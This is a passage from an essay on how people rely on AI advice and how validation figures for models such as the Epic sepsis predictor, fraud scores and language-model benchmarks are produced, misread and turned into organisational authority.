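*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures for decisions that are either right or wrong. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switched to the right answer after being wrong at first when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a person kept the right answer when the AI was wrong. The officer in the table scores 75 per cent (135 of 180) on relative AI reliance and 67 per cent (40 of 60) on relative self-reliance. If she raised the first figure to 85 per cent and kept the second,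 she would get 27 files wrong that the AI got right, instead of 45, and would be more accurate than the model.

A study that reports only one of these numbers can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 per cent compared with explanations based on features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 per cent compared with no explanation. The ranges are wide, but the pattern suggests that examples made people more willing to follow the AI in general. A combined score can hide this kind of effect, because where advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise the score. Explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons,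 but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments. Ten followed Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used an older one that counts any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. The older approach would count 60 of the officer's cases as over-reliance, including the 40 in which she had already made the same mistake. The other two experiments classified outcomes by whether the technology's influence had helped or harmed the decision. Eight of the 22 reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right.

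The experiments behind all these measures also differ from office work. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty asked participants for their own judgement before showing them the advice. The benefits officer never has to give one, and having to commit to an answer may itself make people think harder. Most experiments measured single interactions rather than how reliance develops over time. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose withdrawing the AI at intervals and tracking whether people's unaided performance rises or falls. An agency could use this to learn whether its officers are losing the ability to catch mistakes, although Di Santi and Florida have tried the measure only in a computer simulation.

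### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

The officer in the table also shows a problem with the usual definition of over-reliance. She followed a wrong refusal in 60 of her 105 errors, so she seems to rely on the model too much. But she would have been right more often if she had followed it every time, so she also seems to rely on it too little. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) identifies this contradiction in published research and proposes a definition to remove it.

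They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own first judgement. The officer and the model disagree on 240 files. She follows it on 155, so her reliance level is 65 per cent. The appropriate level is that of a rational decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses whichever recommendation is more likely to be right. If the files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, this decision-maker would follow the model on 180 files, or 75 per cent, so by this definition the officer relies on the model too little.

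The framework then measures how much her mistakes lower her score. The baseline, *R*₀, is the score from always following either the officer or the model, whichever is better overall. Here that is the model's 900. The benchmark, *R*, is the rational decision-maker's score, which is 960 here because the officer and the model are both wrong on the other 40 files. *R*ᵐ falls between the two. It is the best score available to someone who follows the model exactly as often as the officer does but always picks the best files on which to do it, here 935. The officer's score, *B*, is 895.

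reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 25/60 ≈ 0.42

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 40/60 ≈ 0.67

The losses add up to more than one because she scores below the baseline. The larger loss comes from following the model on the wrong files, and a general instruction to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help her identify those files.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI that consistently outperformed them. The rational benchmark was only marginally better than following the AI every time, so participants could add almost nothing to the AI's performance. Another experiment gave people questions from an American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they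 caused over-reliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor discrimination, so making users warier in general would have addressed the smaller problem.

In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. Some apparently poor reliance may therefore come from the form of answer an institution requires.

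This is the most informative of the measures, because it takes account of what the available information justified. It is also the most demanding, because it needs the person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation and the right answer for every case. An agency that could not establish the right answers could not use it. The benchmark is hard to calculate when each case is a unique set of documents, because an analyst who works backwards from the outcomes can always find a pattern that would have predicted them. Guo and colleagues handle this by calculating an upper bound that does not correct for the problem and a lower bound that groups similar cases together.

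### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined more than 300 effect sizes from more than 100 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis whose method they registered in advance. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two improved performance when the people were better than the AI and reduced it when the AI was better, as one would expect from the review condition.

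A newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses an automated system to find and add studies as they appear. Its latest run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (0.45 to 0.61). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it is too early to conclude that combinations are getting worse. Better models could produce such a trend because they leave reviewers fewer errors to correct, so overriding even a few right answers can outweigh the corrections.

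The two averages are compatible, and the officer in the table fits both. She is 78 per cent accurate alone and 89.5 per cent accurate with the model, which is 90 per cent accurate by itself. Which average matters to an agency depends on whether an officer must make the decision. If the law requires an officer to decide every claim, the relevant comparison is with the officer alone, and the model probably helps. If the agency could let the model decide, the reason for keeping the officer has to be that she catches the more serious errors or gives claimants someone to argue with, since on average she will not make the decisions more accurate.

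The comparison with the better of the two is also a strict standard, because an agency has to know which one is better before it can choose. The model's score on old claims may not hold for new ones.

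## What does a validation result show about the next case?

The benefits agency tested its fraud model on 10,000 old claims, but the officer has to decide one new claim. How much she should rely on the test result depends on how the analysts got it.

### How analysts produce a validation figure

The analysts start by choosing a target, the outcome the model has to predict. The agency cares about fraud, but no database lists which claimants were dishonest, so the analysts use "an investigator recorded fraud or serious error" instead. They then copy each claim's label from the investigator's report. Claims that nobody investigated have no label and drop out of the test, even though officers will later see scores on claims just like them.

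The data also has to be split. Developers build the model on one part and hold back the rest, because a model can memorise the claims it learned from and look better than it is. Memorisation can still inflate the result if one claimant has files in both parts. A split by date is usually harder to pass than a random one, since the model has to predict this year's claims from last year's. The analysts then run the model on the held-back claims, compare its scores with the labels and reduce 10,000 comparisons to a few numbers. These are the usual ones:

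- Sensitivity is the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of honest claims that it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right.
- Calibration is the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often the event happens. If it gives 200 claims a 70 per cent chance of fraud, about 140 of them should be fraudulent.
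- The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold for raising a flag. The area under it, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

People often misread the AUC as a rate of correct decisions. The University of Michigan news release *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) states that a model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". The 87% was the AUC, which is how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not.

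A model with a high AUC can also be poorly calibrated. If developers halved every score, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a claim with a 70 per cent chance of fraud would show 35 per cent. Gitau (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that neural networks for medical images tend to be overconfident. Software also often displays only the most likely answer, so a doctor may see the same label for a 52 per cent guess as for a near-certainty.

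### Base rates

The officer needs to know how likely a flag is to be right, which is the model's positive predictive value. That depends on the base rate, the share of claims that are fraudulent. Suppose the model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, and the analysts tested it on 1,000 claims, half of them fraudulent. It flags 450 of the 500 fraudulent claims and 50 of the 500 honest ones, so 90 per cent of its flags are right.

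Now the agency runs the model on 1,000 incoming claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. It flags 18 of the 20 fraudulent claims and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, or about 15.5 per cent. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *t* and base rate *p*,

positive predictive value = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)].

Specificity would have to rise to about 99.8 per cent for 90 per cent of the flags to be right, given the same sensitivity and a base rate of 2 per cent. Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. The model is right on 90 per cent of the incoming claims, while an officer who ignored it and paid everyone would be right on 98 per cent.

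Researchers often test on samples with an unrealistically high base rate, because rare events are expensive to collect. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 53 of the 157 patients (33.8 per cent) had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Among emergency department patients with suspected infections, the rate is 5 to 15 per cent. The researchers warn that neither the model's probabilities nor its thresholds carry over to clinical practice. In real emergency departments, even a model with high specificity may produce mostly false alarms. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a specificity of 95.3 per cent and a positive predictive value of 7.6 per cent.

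Even the 15.5 per cent is an average over 116 flagged claims, and the officer knows more about the one in front of her. Suppose 30 of the 116 claimants had payslips from two companies and a letter explaining why, and one of the 30 was committing fraud. A flag on such a claim is right about 3 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other 86. The agency would know this only if someone had sorted the claims that way. Gitau gives a medical example of a model that recognises typical plasma cells well but fails on a variant that is most common in aggressive cancer. Sorting has limits, because no old claim will match the new one in every detail. At best, the officer can start with the narrowest group large enough to give a stable figure, then use her judgement about how this claim differs from the others in that group.

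### When the patients change

Epic Systems sells record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts on 18 per cent of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67 per cent. About 12 per cent of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

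Different patients explain only part of the drop. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the disagreement was about what to count as sepsis and when. Because the patients, labels and timing all differed, the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

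Researchers in a later Michigan study took the scores of about 77,000 adults and varied only the point at which they stopped counting predictions. With predictions from the whole hospital stay, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture, a test that doctors request when they suspect infection. The model seems to have been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who orders a culture and then sees an alert may take the alert as independent confirmation, even though it partly reflects her own order.

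There is better evidence on how the mix of patients affects a model's performance. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One hospital's patients can also change over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many.

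External tests of the first version have produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The 95 per cent confidence interval at Michigan Medicine was only 0.62 to 0.64. Such an interval accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for differences between hospitals, which were far larger here.

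Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company began work on it in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had retrained it. They set each system's alert threshold to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

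| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alerts that were right | Threshold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 35 |

These AUCs are close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests, and the new version outperformed the old one everywhere. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. So outside validation can support a vendor's claim as well as undermine it.

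The differences between sites still matter to anyone reading an alert. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A score of 20 would have raised an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up between 9.8 and 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases across the sites.

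### Accurate predictions of the wrong outcome

A model can pass every test against its target and still mislead people if the target is a poor stand-in for what they care about. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which looked like an effective proxy for illness because sick people usually cost more.

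Health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had unequal access to care. If two patients have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get an appointment, a model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as less needy. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

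External validation would probably have missed this bias. A second health system would have found that predicted costs closely matched actual costs, because its own patients faced similar barriers. The researchers detected the problem by using a separate measure of health. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer then confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer built a version that predicted a mix of costs and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

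The benefits agency may have the same problem, because its labels may partly reflect confusing paperwork, which people with irregular work are more likely to have. The analysts could check by having investigators interview a random sample of claimants and then comparing the scores with the investigators' findings.

### When experts disagree about the right answer

Some AI predictions have no settled answer to check against. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months watching radiology managers at a large American hospital evaluate five AI tools. The tools had high reported scores. One that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had an AUC of 0.989. Another, which looked for cancer on mammograms, had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than radiologists scored.

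At first the managers treated these figures as a summary of quality and mainly asked how experienced the experts who had made the labels were. Then they ran pilots with labels from their own radiologists, and all five tools disappointed them. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline of a tumour included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

When the managers looked for an explanation, they found that the labelling often bore little resemblance to a radiologist's work. The experts who provided readings for the mammogram tool had looked only at the current image, to keep the comparison with the software fair. Radiologists consider it malpractice not to check earlier images. The managers also began to doubt their own labels. Experts disagreed about where a tumour ended, and nobody knew how consistent the hospital's bone-age readings were.

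The pilots are therefore weaker evidence against the tools than they first appear. The half-scalp result is clearly a mistake, but a bone-age estimate that differs from those of two local radiologists may reflect a different training tradition. The article also does not give the pilots' scores, so readers cannot tell how far performance fell. The managers kept exploring three of the tools, including the one for brain tumours, partly because their existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that "almost anything would be an improvement". The future of the two breast cancer tools was less clear.

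A sepsis model's AUC can change with the definition of sepsis, even when the patients and the model stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second Epic model silently during 198,494 hospital visits and compared its scores with three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports (1.2 per cent of visits had sepsis), 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (2.9 per cent) and 0.85 under a definition for public health surveillance (2.0 per cent).

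Wrong labels also cause a test to count correct answers as errors. Suppose investigators reached the wrong conclusion on 10 claims in every 100. A model that was right about every claim would score 90 per cent, while one that matched the investigators on every claim, including their mistakes, would score 100 per cent. Gitau recommends that developers publish how often their labellers agreed with each other, and he thinks a performance figure can't be interpreted without that information. That seems right, although labellers can agree because they made the same mistake.

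### Testing the model without its users

The sepsis figures so far describe the model by itself, but a patient's treatment depends on how doctors respond to it. An alert helps only if it gets them to act when they otherwise would not have. Wong, Otles and colleagues looked for such cases in their 2021 data. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model raised alerts on 6,971 hospital stays, so an alert could have helped in about one of every 38 of those stays, and a tired doctor might still have dismissed it.

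This calculation suggests that the first version was nearly useless, but a trial with real users found a benefit. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported from a randomised trial that emergency patients received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the model's warnings. The trial was published before Epic released the second version. Both pharmacists and doctors received the warnings, so the faster treatment may be partly due to how MetroHealth organised its response.

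A model's score when tested alone, whether good or poor, does not establish whether people working with the model will form a useful team. If officers stop reading letters once a risk score appears, the team may perform worse than the test implied, and no test of the model alone can detect that. The 2026 validation at four health systems has the same limitation, since Wong, Currey and colleagues say they did not design it to measure the effect on deaths or other outcomes.

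### Language-model benchmarks

An agency that buys a language model usually has less evidence to go on than a hospital with a sepsis model. The vendor offers benchmark scores in areas such as reasoning or programming, but the agency wants to summarise tenants' files. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised researchers for treating a few benchmarks, including ImageNet for images and GLUE for language, as measures of general ability. They argued that no finite set of test items can represent seeing or understanding in general.

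Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* and found weaknesses in construct validity, including how designers defined the abilities they meant to measure, chose tasks to represent them and scored the answers. Only 16 per cent of the studies used statistical tests to compare models, so readers often could not tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

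Even a benchmark with a narrow, practical target can have bad labels and overlap with training data. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, and a model solves one when its code passes a set of automated tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and withdrew its support. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or a sixth of the benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. The auditors also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

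Faulty tests lower a model's score and earlier exposure to the problems raises it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low. OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, after an audit in 2026.

The agency would learn more from a small test of its own. Staff could take 200 closed files, list the facts that a fair decision would need and count how many appear in the model's summaries. This would show whether the model tends to drop details such as a company's change of name, which a programming score cannot show. The agency would have to repeat the test when the vendor updated the model, and keep the files private to keep them out of training data.

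### Validation or explanation?

Despite these faults, validation finds errors that people working with a model cannot see. A nurse can notice that an alert was false, but when the model misses a case, there is no alert for her to judge. Researchers had to go through thousands of records to find the 67 per cent of cases that the first sepsis model missed. The racial bias in the cost model was equally hard to spot from any single patient's score.

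Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators should rely mainly on validation rather than explanations. Methods for explaining complex models are often unreliable, and a plausible explanation can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Testing outputs is more practical when explaining a model would be very expensive or make it less accurate. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after deployment. They also warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy where explanation is affordable, and they leave open how well anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

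Supporters of this approach often cite aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* replies that people accept unexplained success only in some settings. A patient may take a pill without knowing how it works, but a doctor who consults a radiologist expects more than a bare association. The paper also argues that a good reason to trust one method is not automatically a reason to trust a new technology derived from it. The sepsis results lend some support to this last objection, since a model's record at one hospital was often a poor guide to its performance at another.

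I would not rank validation above explanation for every purpose, and the first sepsis model shows why.

The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. Anyone who knew that could have guessed, before running a test, that the model's predictions might reflect the doctors' suspicions. Only the Michigan researchers' comparison of early and late predictions showed how much of the model's apparent accuracy disappeared without those suspicions.

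## How does a validated model gain authority inside an organisation?

The analysts who tested the benefits agency's fraud model know what their figures leave out, but the officer who signs refusals has never seen those figures. She knows the model as an approved system that puts a banner on her screen. Several people handled the test result before it reached her in that form. The whole process has seven stages: a test score, a summary for buyers or regulators, an approval, a default in the workflow, an individual sign-off, a case record, and the reuse of that record as evidence or training data.

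### From a test score to a case record

Suppose the analysts find that 80 per cent of the model's flags on old claims were right. They report that they tested only investigated claims, most of them from large cities, and that investigators did not always agree on what counted as fraud. The score gives other people a comparison they can repeat and discuss. To produce it, the analysts reduced each claim to a flag and a label, setting aside everything else in the file, including letters from employers.

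The agency's board has to choose between vendors, so a manager copies the figure onto a slide. The slide lets people without statistical training use the result, but it leaves out the qualifications, so a board member who sees only "80 per cent" has no reason to ask about rural claims.

The director then approves the model, which gives staff permission to use it and makes a named person answerable for the choice. Approval is a yes-or-no decision, so a model that barely passed has the same status as one that passed easily. Approval also tends to remain in place after the evidence for it is out of date. If the mix of claims changes next year, the model will keep its approval until someone reviews the decision.

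Next, developers build the model into the case system. When the officer opens a flagged claim, "refuse" is already selected. She can accept it with one click, but to pay the claim she has to type a reason and wait for a supervisor. This default gives the score influence over her decision, because disagreeing takes longer than agreeing. She no longer decides whether to consult the model, and if she joined last month, she may not know that anyone tested it.

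Her signature turns the model's output into an agency decision. It also makes her responsible for that decision, and she may later take the blame for a mistake that began with someone else. The signature is the same whether she spends twenty minutes on the file or ten seconds on the banner.

The case record lists the refusal, a reason code such as "undeclared income" and the officer's name. Colleagues can then find the decision, count it and rely on it. If the record omits the score and the preselected button, they cannot tell how much of the decision came from the model. If the claimant applies again and is flagged, a colleague may treat the new flag and the old refusal as two independent findings, although both came from the same model.

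Everyone in this chain may have acted reasonably. The manager shortened the report because the board had ten minutes for the item, and the record has no field for unread letters because nobody asked for one.

### When the records confirm the model

The agency may later use these records to judge the model that helped to create them. Suppose the model recommends refusing 1,000 claims a year, and 800 of those refusals are right. Suppose also, generously, that officers who open a file always judge it correctly. In the first year they open half the files, picked at random, and override 100 wrong refusals. A manager reports 90 per cent agreement and tells staff that the model is doing well, so they open fewer files in each of the next two years.

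| Year | Files opened | Overrides | Recorded agreement | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 96% | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 99% | 80% | 81% |

The model is no better in the third year than in the first. Agreement rises only because officers check less. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of the agency's decisions falls by one percentage point for each point that agreement rises.

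Suppose the agency uses the third year's records to train and test a replacement. They contain 990 refusals and 10 payments, and 190 of the refusals are wrong. If the agency chose the model that best matched these records, it would choose one that copied the old model on every claim over one that got all 1,000 claims right. The copy would match the records 99 per cent of the time, while the correct model would match them only 81 per cent of the time because it would disagree with the 190 wrong refusals.

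Appeals would correct some of the 190 labels, if someone updates the records when a claimant wins. The example also covers only the claims that the model flagged. Officers pay most of the others without an investigation. If developers label all those uninvestigated claims as honest, they train the next model to miss the frauds that the old one missed.

### What regulatory clearance certifies

The benefits agency is invented, but medical devices provide a real example of the summary and approval stages, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that 222 AI products took this route between 2015 and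 2020. A device with no equivalent must go through a stricter review.

A new medical device can be cleared because it resembles an older one, which may have been cleared the same way. If nobody tested the oldest device properly, the later ones may not have been properly tested either. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of software that assesses plaque in the coronary arteries, concludes that clearance certifies equivalence to an earlier device. Clearance does not establish that the product helps patients, or even that two cleared products would give comparable results on the same scan.

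*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices authorised up to August 2024. Of these devices, 24 per cent had no clinical performance study, and 44 per cent had studies that their sponsors had not reported publicly. Only 8 per cent of the studies were prospective, collecting data on new patients instead of using old records, and 2 per cent were randomised trials.

A newer count gives much smaller numbers. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 per cent) to registered trials and 12 (0.9 per cent) to peer-reviewed publications. Three devices (0.2 per cent) had trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Radiology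 accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34.

The counts differ so much mainly because the researchers looked for different things. In the review of 903 devices, any clinical performance study counted. Abulibdeh and colleagues took trial registrations from the FDA's summary pages and followed them to publications, and also ran an automated search for studies of patient outcomes. If a hospital tested a device on its old scans and published the accuracy, that paper would probably not be among their 12. Their figures are therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count of published validation. The trials they found are also weaker than the headline suggests, since their own breakdown classes four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective.

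Neither count proves that the devices work badly. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the FDA also monitors devices in ways the public cannot see, so missing publications do not necessarily mean poor oversight. A hospital choosing between products still has little information. According to *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, clearances often rest on old, unpublished records that the company owns and that come from a single institution. The hospital learns that the device passed but not which patients the company tested it on, the same information that the manager left off the slide.

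Some evidence suggests that clinical validation matters for safety. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that devices approved without it are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. That association could partly reflect differences between types of device, because some are easier to test than others.

Patients want approval to reflect a tool's quality. In *Preparing for an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Future*, participants asked for a governing body to evaluate AI tools before endorsing them for clinical care. This is a sensible request. For a tool to be "FDA-cleared", the regulator may have assessed only how closely it resembles an older one, but a patient who doesn't know the regulatory route might reasonably think the tool has had the kind of evaluation participants asked for.

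### Rules, numbers, audits and ceremonies

Sociologists and historians explained why organisations accept such approvals long before machine learning. In *Economy and Society*, Max Weber distinguished authority based on rules from authority based on tradition or a leader's personal gifts. Under rule-based authority, people obey an office rather than the person who holds it. They accept an order because an official gave it within her powers and by the proper procedure. On this account, the benefits officer can follow the model without an opinion on its accuracy, because she is obeying the director's instruction to use it.

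Weber's account fits AI less well when the officer has to justify a refusal. An official who applies a rule can cite the rule and the fact that made it apply to the claim. Developers choose how a machine-learning model learns from old cases, but nobody enacts the resulting weights as rules. The officer can cite the instruction to use the model's score, but she may be unable to cite anything that explains the score.

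Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict numerical methods when they are too weak to resist powerful outsiders who distrust their judgement. Engineers in the US Army Corps formalised their cost-benefit analysis under pressure from rival agencies and other opponents, whereas French state engineers had enough standing to keep more discretion. If Porter is right, people whose judgement carries little weight will be the keenest to display a model's score.

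A cost-benefit analysis lists its items, so an opponent of a dam can dispute the value that the engineers gave to irrigation. A fraud score has the impersonal look that Porter described, but a claimant usually cannot examine and dispute its components.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting scholar, examined the growth of auditing in Britain. Auditors often cannot judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they check whether an organisation has a system for managing quality. Staff learn to produce the documents auditors want. Power called such audits "rituals of verification" because they can reassure people without revealing much about the work. A log of officers' sign-offs could easily become such a ritual.

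However, researchers can test a model's predictions, as the Michigan team did with the sepsis alerts, more directly than an auditor can judge a school. Validation is more likely to become a ritual where the outcome stays hidden, as when a claimant accepts a wrongful refusal and never appeals.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many procedures because other people regard them as modern and proper. Having the procedure brings legitimacy and resources, even if it does not improve the work. When it gets in the way, staff keep it on paper and carry on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers help by assuming good faith and not inspecting too closely. A hospital might therefore buy an AI tool, mention it in the annual report and let its doctors ignore it. But staff cannot carry on as before if the software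 issues the decision itself.

### What staff do with the outputs

Some employers have removed that choice but still expect staff to explain the result. In *Let Me Explain*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) compared three such workplaces using observation, interviews and company documents. They studied loan consultants at a large German bank, seed sorters at a biotechnology company and recruiters at a global consumer goods firm. In each, AI had taken over a decision that experts used to make, and the experts could not easily overrule it.

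The loan consultants entered a customer's data and clicked a button. If the tool rejected the application, it produced a page of reasons, which the consultants sometimes found baffling. They did not show customers this page and gave their own reasons instead. One consultant asked, "How should the customer know?" and found it convenient to blame new income thresholds caused by inflation.

The decoupling here is between the bank's decision, which followed the model exactly, and the explanation given for it. Meyer and Rowan's theory would not lead anyone to look there. A note of the conversation would attribute the refusal to an expert's reason, although the expert had neither made the decision nor understood it. Anyone who later used such notes to study why the bank refuses loans would find reasons that the consultants had invented.

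The recruiters behaved much as Porter's theory predicts. Senior managers had long dismissed their judgement, so when a tool began to select candidates, the recruiters put its personality scores on their slides. One said that the outputs "empower" the team by giving it an objective data point. Customers at the bank and managers at the seed company already respected the experts' knowledge, and the experts there at first hid the outputs.

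Managers soon asked what a score of 59 meant. The recruiters then spent four months working with developers on a new report that compared each candidate with high- and low-performing employees. The recruiters chose the comparison groups and wrote the descriptions of the scores, but they presented the report as the tool's neutral output. The managers had rejected the recruiters' judgement when they could see it, but they accepted some of it when it came in the report. One senior manager doubted a candidate's motivation but still favoured her, partly because she had the highest AI score.

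When the machine rejected a batch, the seed sorters at first blamed colour without knowing whether that was the reason. Supply chain managers kept asking for more information because they needed to know which country a batch would suit. The sorters began to study the machine's images and ran small projects comparing features in them with how the seeds performed in the field. Weekly meetings with the managers gave them more questions to investigate. The sorters gained authority, and they also learned something about seeds that neither they nor the managers had known.

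Mayer and colleagues studied whether clients accepted the experts' explanations, so their results do not show whether the bank, the recruiters or the seed company made better decisions. The cases also differ because a seed buyer eventually finds out whether the plants came up, while a bank never learns whether a rejected customer would have repaid the loan.

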